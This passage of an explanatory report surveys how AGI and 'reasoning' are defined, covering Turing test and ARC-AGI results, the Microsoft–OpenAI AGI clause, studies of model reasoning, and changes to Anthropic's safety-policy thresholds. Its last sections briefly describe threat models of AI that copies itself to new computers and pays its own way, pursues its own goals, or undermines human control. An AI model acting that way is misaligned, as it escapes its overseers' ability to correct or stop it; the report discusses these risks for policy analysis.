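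| System | Judges who took it for the person | Judges who identified it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% | 79% |

If passing means that judges can't tell the machine from the person, judges should pick the model as the human about 50% of the time, and the models reached that level only with the persona. Turing's forecast was that judges would make the correct identification no more than 70% of the time, and both models met that standard even without the persona. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person nearly three times out of four. This suggests that they were relying on cues a model can produce on request, such as casual spelling, rather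 than that the model was more human than the person.

Scientific American wrote that the result "barely made the news". No contract or law depended on it, and many researchers had long since stopped treating the game as a test of intelligence. Turing had offered the game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, and he had not said in advance that passing wouldn't count. Jones and Bergen described it as a test of how humanlike a machine seems rather than a direct test of intelligence, but they did so in the same paper that reported the results. Anyone who had accepted Turing's substitution and dropped it in 2025 therefore changed their criterion, though they had a decent reason, because a five-minute chat tests very little of what people now want from AI.

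### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a set of puzzles with his definition in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everybody has, such as how to count and recognise objects, so memorised facts help little. The second version uses harder puzzles of the same kind. The third consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its scores also depend on how many actions a system takes compared with people.

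| Test | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% for the best competition entry in 2020; 0% for GPT-3 | 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, or 87.5% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single figures for reasoning models; 24% for the best competition entry that year | 91.25% for the best competition entry in December 2026 |
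| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0% to 0.37% for leading models | 70.3% or 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on the set-up; 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up |

*ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* (Particle.news) gives the early scores for the third test, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest scores for the last two. Competition entries must run offline, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the commercial models' scores.

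Some of the progress on the second test resembles what happened in chess. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. A model that small can hardly be generally intelligent, which suggests that people can build specialised solvers for these puzzles too. Specialisation doesn't explain the results of commercial models, which can also do many other things.

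The third test did not last long. In May 2026 the best score in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* was still 0.43%. In July, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, handicapped its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI turned on one setting that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and another that condensed long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

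By September, ARC Prize was testing models with two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its "provider adapter" lets a model use its maker's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

There is a good argument for each harness. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and it seems odd not to let a model do the same. But the standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the change it asked for. ARC Prize handled this well by publishing both scores, so readers who distrust the new harness still have the old result.

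The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but leading models had scored under 1% that spring.

It is less clear whether Astra learned "as efficiently as a human can". ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. In its original analysis, Astra with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after launch, as Constantin reports. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Astra compares less well on cost. People cost about $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, so the $18,817 that ARC Prize spent on Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. The number of actions, on which Astra did better,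 is the more relevant measure because Chollet's definition is about experience, not cost.

ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was AGI. It says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". That answers the charge that it moved the goalposts on the third test. Its defense is weaker for the first test, because Chollet's best-known statement that passing did not mean a system was AGI came in December 2024, together with o3's score.

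He said on the same occasion that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A machine could meet this criterion, but the next test may not fit it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and wants it to require original ideas. The foundation is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Most people rarely have an original idea of any consequence, and improving AI systems is not something ordinary people do. If ordinary people can't do the new tasks, a machine's failure on them won't be evidence that it falls short of human level.

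### Verdicts on the models of late 2026

The strongest public models at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, are classified differently under each of the five definitions.

| Definition | Do these models meet it? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Almost certainly, for short conversations | How long the judge has, how expert the judge is, and what prompt the model gets |
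| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Nobody has shown it | Whether physical work counts, and how well the models do real jobs |
| Chollet, 2019 | Yes in ARC-AGI-3's games, unproven elsewhere | Whether the provider's memory features count as part of the system |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | At least "Emerging" and probably "Competent" | Which tasks the evaluator picks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Probably not | Whether a model with external memory can store what it learns |

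It is unclear whether Astra meets the charter's definition, partly because OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, the company's own test of professional work (EconoTimes, 2026). GDPval uses tasks from dozens of occupations, but a good result would not settle the question, because a job involves more than well-specified tasks. If physical work counts, a model that only operates a computer does not meet the definition unless computer work makes up most of the economic value.

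As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores under the 2025 scheme only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would score higher than 57, but if their long-term memory storage were still at zero, they could score at most 90, short of the 100 the definition requires.

Whether it is still at zero depends on what evaluators count as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that conceal a missing ability. A strict evaluator could say the same of the condensed conversations behind Astra's 99.9%. But users buy the model and its memory features as one product, so someone judging whether that product can replace a worker or help a criminal has no reason to test the model without them. The UN's weapons negotiators faced the same problem when they had to say which components "operating together"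 make up a weapon. If a definition of AGI doesn't specify what belongs to the system, evaluators can disagree about whether the same product meets it.

### Whether AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a 2026 comment in Nature that AGI already exists. (This is Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of ability. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has, or a humanlike way of working. They also argue that people judge one another's intelligence from behaviour and should judge machines in the same way. As evidence, they point to current models, which converse convincingly, solve hard mathematical problems and do useful work in many fields.

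If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The premise about behaviour is the stronger one, even though Deep Blue played expert chess without the abilities that people use to play it. Deep Blue could only play chess. A model's performance across hundreds of unrelated tasks is much harder to explain by a separate trick for each, so its breadth is evidence of something general. The weaker premise is that this much breadth and depth is sufficient for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues are right that perfection shouldn't be required, but that doesn't establish which shortcomings matter.

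Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a looser claim when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing reported by Axios, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed the view to the company and presented it alongside the charter's definition. But OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026).

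Brockman stated few premises. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" in a remark quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and suggested that people might later look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads this as a historical claim, like saying that the first smartphone began the smartphone era before it could do what later ones did. That reading is fair, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to refute in 2026. It also makes the claim a poor basis for deciding whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work.

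Most opponents say that the evidence falls short, which is easier to defend than saying that the models aren't intelligent. Their case assumes that AGI must include competence in open-ended situations and lasting learning, and that nobody has yet shown either in these models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra impressive but says its robustness is unknown and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can't resolve this, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges. Bauschard settles on "proto-AGI" and adds open-ended invention to the abilities Astra hasn't demonstrated.

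On lasting learning, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) tests a strong claim that AGI has arrived against several families of definitions. The claim fails against the family that includes Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, because that family requires ability across the whole profile. However, the evidence comes from 2025 models, which are old for this field, so it better supports calling the claim unproven than calling it false.

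The main disagreement is therefore about whether a serious gap in one ability rules out general intelligence. The analogy with amnesia can also support calling these models AGI, since few people would say that someone who can no longer form new memories has lost their general intelligence, even though they are badly impaired. But such a person usually acquired their abilities through decades of remembering things, and would make a poor employee in most jobs. It may be reasonable to call these models AGI when the question is about minds, and to refuse when it is about replacing workers.

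The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people, because different abilities serve different problems and sometimes conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. If she is right, no discovery about Astra could settle whether it is AGI. People would have to assess particular abilities instead, as they already do under most safety policies.

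### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI had to decide what counted as AGI because, for several years, terms of their contract depended on whether it had been reached. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit board, wanted to keep a technology as consequential as AGI out of commercial control, so Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. According to OpenAI's website, the board would determine when the company had attained AGI as defined in its charter.

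The table lists the four known sets of terms and what each would have meant if OpenAI had formally declared Astra to be AGI.

| Terms | Who or what decided | Which rights depended on AGI | Effect of declaring Astra to be AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms, which covered only earlier technology | Microsoft gets no rights to Astra |
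| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology | None until OpenAI can show such earnings |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, then an independent expert panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods, its share of revenue, and limits on its own AGI work | If the panel agrees, exclusivity, research access and the revenue share end, but Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032 |
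| April 2026 | Nobody | None in the published terms | None |

The original arrangement let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI. Unlike a company facing costly safeguards, OpenAI had a reason to interpret its definition broadly, because declaring AGI would have freed its best technology from Microsoft's licence. The nonprofit board was supposed to disregard that incentive, but Microsoft had no way to check whether it did.

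In December 2024, journalists reported that an agreement from the previous year had tied AGI to systems capable of generating at least $100 billion in profit. This replaced a test of capability with a test of profit, which is understandable because accountants can measure profit but not intelligence. Profit is still a bad proxy, since narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. The test is just as likely to miss a system that does everything people can. If several companies had equally capable systems, competition could keep prices too low for any of them to earn $100 billion.

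Microsoft (2025) announced the next terms in October of that year, when OpenAI was restructuring its business. An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Until it did, Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and receive a share of OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI could offer access through its programming interface only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft would also have access to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, but any models it built for this with OpenAI's technology before a declaration had to stay below agreed limits on computing.

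The panel was an improvement because it took the final decision away from OpenAI. But the companies didn't announce who would sit on it or what definition it would use, and its answer could have been yes or no depending on which of the five definitions above it chose. They dealt with the problem more effectively by making less depend on the answer. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a finding that AGI had arrived could no longer cut Microsoft off from the technology altogether. In the terms of the invented safety policy, the companies had changed both the test and the response.

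Six months later, Microsoft and OpenAI removed most of what was left of the AGI terms. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts that share at 20%. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm, interpreted the new wording as removing the AGI condition. The published terms don't mention what happened to the research rights or the computing limits. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a revision in July, but it describes the same loss of exclusivity that Microsoft announced in April, so this is probably not a further change.

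Replacing a capability with a date made sense for this contract because the two companies needed to know how long payments and licences would last, and they could not dispute whether 2030 had arrived. The same solution would not work for a safety rule, which is meant to respond to what a model can do.

Brockman spoke about Astra a little over four months after the April announcement. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the report that Siegler quotes. Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. Under the terms of October 2025, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, with exclusive rights and a fifth of OpenAI's revenue depending on the answer. The timing doesn't prove that Brockman had been waiting for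 the clause to be removed, since Astra was also a much stronger model than its predecessors.

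## Reasoning

No known contract like Microsoft and OpenAI's has depended on whether a machine can reason, so nobody has had to settle on one meaning of the word. People use it in at least four senses, and a simple sum is enough to tell them apart. The first 50 odd numbers add up to 2,500.

| Sense of "reasoning" | What it takes in this case | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Producing correct answers to multi-step problems | Answering 2,500 | Mark the final answer |
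| Following valid steps | Adding the numbers, or proving a formula, without a mistake | Check every line |
| Coping with unfamiliar or altered problems | Also getting 3,000 when the 50 odd numbers start at 11 | Change the problem or write a new one |
| Understanding why a result holds | Seeing why the sum is always a square | Ask for an explanation, though nobody agrees on how to mark it |

This is because an odd number of dots, laid along two sides of a square of dots, makes the next larger square. Three dots around one make four, and five more make nine.

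People and programs often have one of these abilities without the others. A student who has memorised 2,500 has only the first. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones, is excellent at the second, but hardly anyone would say it understands the proof. People who see the pattern can make slips when they add 50 numbers by hand. AI companies have added another use of the word "reasoning" by selling "reasoning models", which they train to write out long working before they answer. That name describes how a model produces its answer, and it applies even when the working is wrong.

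### Word problems with altered details

Two studies by Apple researchers became standard citations for the claim that language models don't really reason. Both tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are now dated.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) defined logical reasoning as a person or machine's use of logical steps to reach a novel goal, which combines the second and third senses. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that may have leaked into models' training data, into templates. From each template they generated 50 versions with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

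In one problem of this last kind, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The study covered 25 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of them:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
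|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate steps from their training data.

The first reply, *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024), criticized research on language models for leaving much open to interpretation, especially in areas without precise definitions, such as "reasoning". It also argued that the Apple team had used the wrong significance test, because the score on the original questions is itself uncertain. A score of 85 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's fall to 80.7 could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues later conceded that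 the drops were not significant under their critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, a reanalysis of 20 open-weight models, also found that many of the drops were statistically weak and attributed them partly to biases in the dataset.

Chance can't explain a fall from 85% to 18%, so the results with irrelevant clauses are by far the best evidence in the study. They show that these models coped badly with one kind of altered problem, but not that the models follow no valid steps, because a model that subtracts five kiwis may do everything else correctly. It may also have assumed, as schoolchildren learn to, that every number in a problem is meant to be used. The study has no children's scores for comparison. It nevertheless discusses these results under the question of whether models "really understand mathematical concepts", which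 is the fourth sense, although it defines reasoning by the second and third.

The best model in the study was also the least affected by irrelevant clauses, which suggests that developers could reduce this weakness. People still commonly cite the paper, as the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* points out, but its results come from models that are now more than two years old.

### The Tower of Hanoi

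In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers moved from school problems to four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In checkers jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In the fourth puzzle, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

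Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while a simulator checked its moves. On easy puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on hard ones. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which they began to fail almost completely, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

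The best-known reply concerns the length of the answer. To move *n* discs, a player must move the *n* − 1 smaller discs out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller discs back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^*n* − 1. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) puts each move at about ten tokens. The last two columns of the table give the chance of a flawless list if every move is equally likely to be right, independently of the others.

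| Discs | Moves | Tokens | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | About 0 | 4% |

With 15 discs, the answer is five times as long as the models were allowed to write, so no model could have produced it, however well it reasoned. Even a model that had enough space and got 9,999 moves in 10,000 right would nearly always fail. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

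This objection is decisive for 15 discs but not for eight, which need only about 2,550 tokens. The reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early deliberately, and some did write that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues dropped sizes above 12 discs from their revised paper, but they reply that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Saving space would not explain an illegal move at that point.

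Small random slips don't fit the results well either. A model that got one move in 40 wrong would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at it. The replication *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that answer length isn't the whole explanation. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, so each answer was short, but the model still had trouble at around eight discs.

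The critics were plainly right about river crossing. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored the models as failing them. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. That takes 197 crossings but almost no thought, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases and pointed out that the models they tested had mostly failed from the three-pair puzzle onwards, which takes 11 crossings with three pairs.

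Both sides were partly right because they used "reasoning" in different senses. Lawsen counted a correct program as evidence of intact reasoning. Such a program does show that a model can produce the method, although this one is so common in textbooks that the model may be reproducing it from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues wanted the model to carry out the steps itself, as a student must in an integration exam that bans software, and that is a reasonable thing to measure. But they published no human scores on the puzzles, and few people would conclude that a mathematician was unable to reason because she lost track at move 40 of a Tower of Hanoi while working without a board.

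### Long puzzles after 2025

Within months, a much weaker model completed a far longer list of moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the general strategy and the current position and returned one move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

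Voting makes errors much rarer. If a single call is right with probability *p*, and the wrong answers all agree, the chance that the right answer wins by *k* votes is 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the system errs about once in a billion moves and has a 99.9% chance of finishing all 20 discs, while a model that made one attempt at each move would have almost no chance.

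Voting fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this in checkers jumping, where most moves were easy but models got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. Letting a model look eight moves ahead, and comparing forecasts made from neighbouring positions, corrected many of these errors. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 pieces on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. In the Apple study, models' accuracy had collapsed at about four pieces a side, or 24 moves.

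Pushkin and Abbé, who both list Apple among their affiliations, attribute the earlier failures to execution rather than planning. Their experiment can't test that, because they supplied the strategy, as Meyerson and colleagues did. Both results are good evidence about how well a model can follow valid steps over a long stretch when software helps by splitting up the task. They provide little evidence about whether a model could have found the strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle.

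### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a better test of reasoning, because its problems are new and graders mark whole proofs instead of final answers. In July 2025, a month after *The Illusion of Thinking* appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. So some models were producing valid arguments for unfamiliar problems at about the time that others were failing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs. These results are consistent, because the two tasks draw on different abilities that are both called reasoning.

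Unlike research problems, olympiad problems have fairly short solutions that their setters already know. In mid-2026, mathematicians were drawing a new line between people and machines: AI could execute but not decide direction (kubuondr, 2026, *AI in mathematics 2026*). Seven weeks later, kubuondr was treating that remark as dated. *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI solved one of the field's biggest open problems in early September.

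On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Michael Rubinstein's checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

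This leaves little to dispute in the first three senses, since the result is correct, a computer has verified each step, and nobody had managed it in 167 years. A sceptic can still ask how much of the work was Alpöge's, or say that reasoning requires understanding. The original proof illustrates the last point. Someone reading one line a second without sleep would need 197 days to get through it, and could finish convinced that the hypothesis is true without having learned why.

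### The Fields medallists' statement

Ten weeks before that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many fields. But they called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal, conceptual understanding, and said AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

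The medallists' argument has the same structure as the one about chess. They write that when a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a certain sign of new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work, so a proof no longer guarantees the insights and understanding that used to come with it.

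The medallists are saying what mathematics is for, not redefining reasoning. They don't deny that the machines reason, and they set no further test for a machine to pass. Someone could consider the proof of the Riemann hypothesis flawless reasoning and still agree with them. They care about *human* understanding, so a machine that completely understood its proof would not satisfy them until people understood it too.

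Mathematicians held this view long before AI threatened them. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, set it out in a 1994 essay, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He rejected the assumption that progress consists of proving theorems and preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding. A passage quoted in *Wittgenstein and Thurston on Understanding* (2006) compares counting theorems to printing out the first 10,000 primes, and concludes: "What we are producing is human understanding." The essay also discusses the 1976 proof by Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who used a long computer calculation to show that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought the resulting controversy reflected a wish to understand the proof and had little to do with whether it was correct.

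One famous essay does not establish what a profession believes. *As Thurston Says* criticises writers on mathematics education for generalising from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, with Thurston's essay as a main example. It also reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is not among the 25, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

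The profession's rewards have also gone to proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, not for an explanation that students could follow. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work, and that the field was rewarding it as the product long before anyone trained a model. That seems right. The criterion is at least 32 years old, so the medallists did not invent it to escape an embarrassing result, but mathematicians could neglect it while proofs and understanding usually came together.

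Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, offers a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes too. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If understanding requires one person to grasp the whole proof, then mathematicians already had theorems they didn't understand before AI. If it's enough for a community of specialists to understand a proof together, they could come to understand a machine's proof as well. The medallists themselves describe understanding as a long communal process, so the practical disagreement is whether enough mathematicians will want to spend years on a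 proof a machine has already finished.

### Why "reasoning" is rarely a trigger

A law that used the phrase "can reason" would have to specify a test, because the same model would pass under some of the four senses and fail under others. Reasoning ability is also a poor measure of danger. A model that is very good at reasoning about discs and pegs threatens nobody, while one that recites a memorised recipe for a pathogen might, so companies' safety policies mostly name the harm instead. Britain's 2018 statement on autonomous weapons was an exception. It made reasoning part of the definition, which is why the Phalanx fell outside it. Google DeepMind's safety framework included levels of "instrumental reasoning" in 2025, but it defined them by whether a model could undermine human control.

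Changes in the meaning of "reasoning" affect what people expect of AI more than what they are obliged to do. The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal both covered *The Illusion of Thinking*, and a reader who came away believing that AI models could not reason would have been badly prepared for the next 17 months. The effects are more concrete in mathematics. Supervisors give students problems to develop their skills, and hiring committees treat a solved problem as evidence of ability. Once a student can get the solution from a model, committees will need another way to find out who understands it.

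## Automated AI research as a threshold in company safety policies

AI companies' safety policies seldom mention reasoning, but several have a threshold for AI that can do research, especially the research that produces better AI. The worry is that each improved system will speed up the next improvement, until people have too little time to notice a new danger and respond. Anthropic has had a threshold for autonomous AI since 2023 and one for AI research since 2024, and it has rewritten them repeatedly.

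| Version | What AI systems had to do | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Replicate and adapt autonomously | It wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats |
| 2.0, October 2024 | "Significantly advance AI development"; autonomy became a "checkpoint" | Autonomy at the levels first chosen did not call for stronger safeguards, but faster AI development might outrun evaluators |
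| 2.1, March 2025 | Fully automate entry-level AI research (lower level), or dramatically speed up "effective scaling" (higher level) | To clarify which capabilities need stronger safeguards than it already had |
| 3.0, February 2026 | "Compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | A working definition, part of a rewrite of the whole policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Readers could have taken the February wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
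| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI | Steady progress should not count, even if AI is what keeps it steady |

Versions 2.2, 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy. The July wording seems to have stayed in force through the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 12 November the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page was still a risk report from August.

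### From self-replication to research

A system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation could keep itself running without people, for instance by copying itself to new computers and finding money to pay for them. Anthropic's 2023 policy automatically required stronger safeguards for a model with this ability. From October 2024, Anthropic would only evaluate such a model further and prepare the safeguards faster. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had chosen the original trigger "to establish some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". The company had since decided that the abilities it first described did not require its next set of safeguards, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3).

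This explanation is candid and may well be right. But a company could give it for almost any threshold written before anybody understood the danger, which is a good reason to expect that the first version of a capability threshold won't last.

The October 2024 version also changed the burden of proof. Anthropic stopped relying on tests named in advance, because these could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Instead, the company would make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the doubt as a reason for more safeguards.

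In March 2025, Anthropic separated two abilities that its AI research threshold had combined: doing the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up effective scaling, which counts both growth in computing and improvements in methods that let developers get more from each computer. A model could do a junior researcher's whole job without speeding up the field much, for example if researchers spend most of their time waiting for scarce computers to finish their experiments.

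### The entry-level researcher disappears

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. For a model past the threshold, Anthropic had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain what it had done about them. It published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

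Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level threshold. It kept only a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of "large, top-tier teams of human researchers". The test for this was whether AI could compress two years of progress into one.

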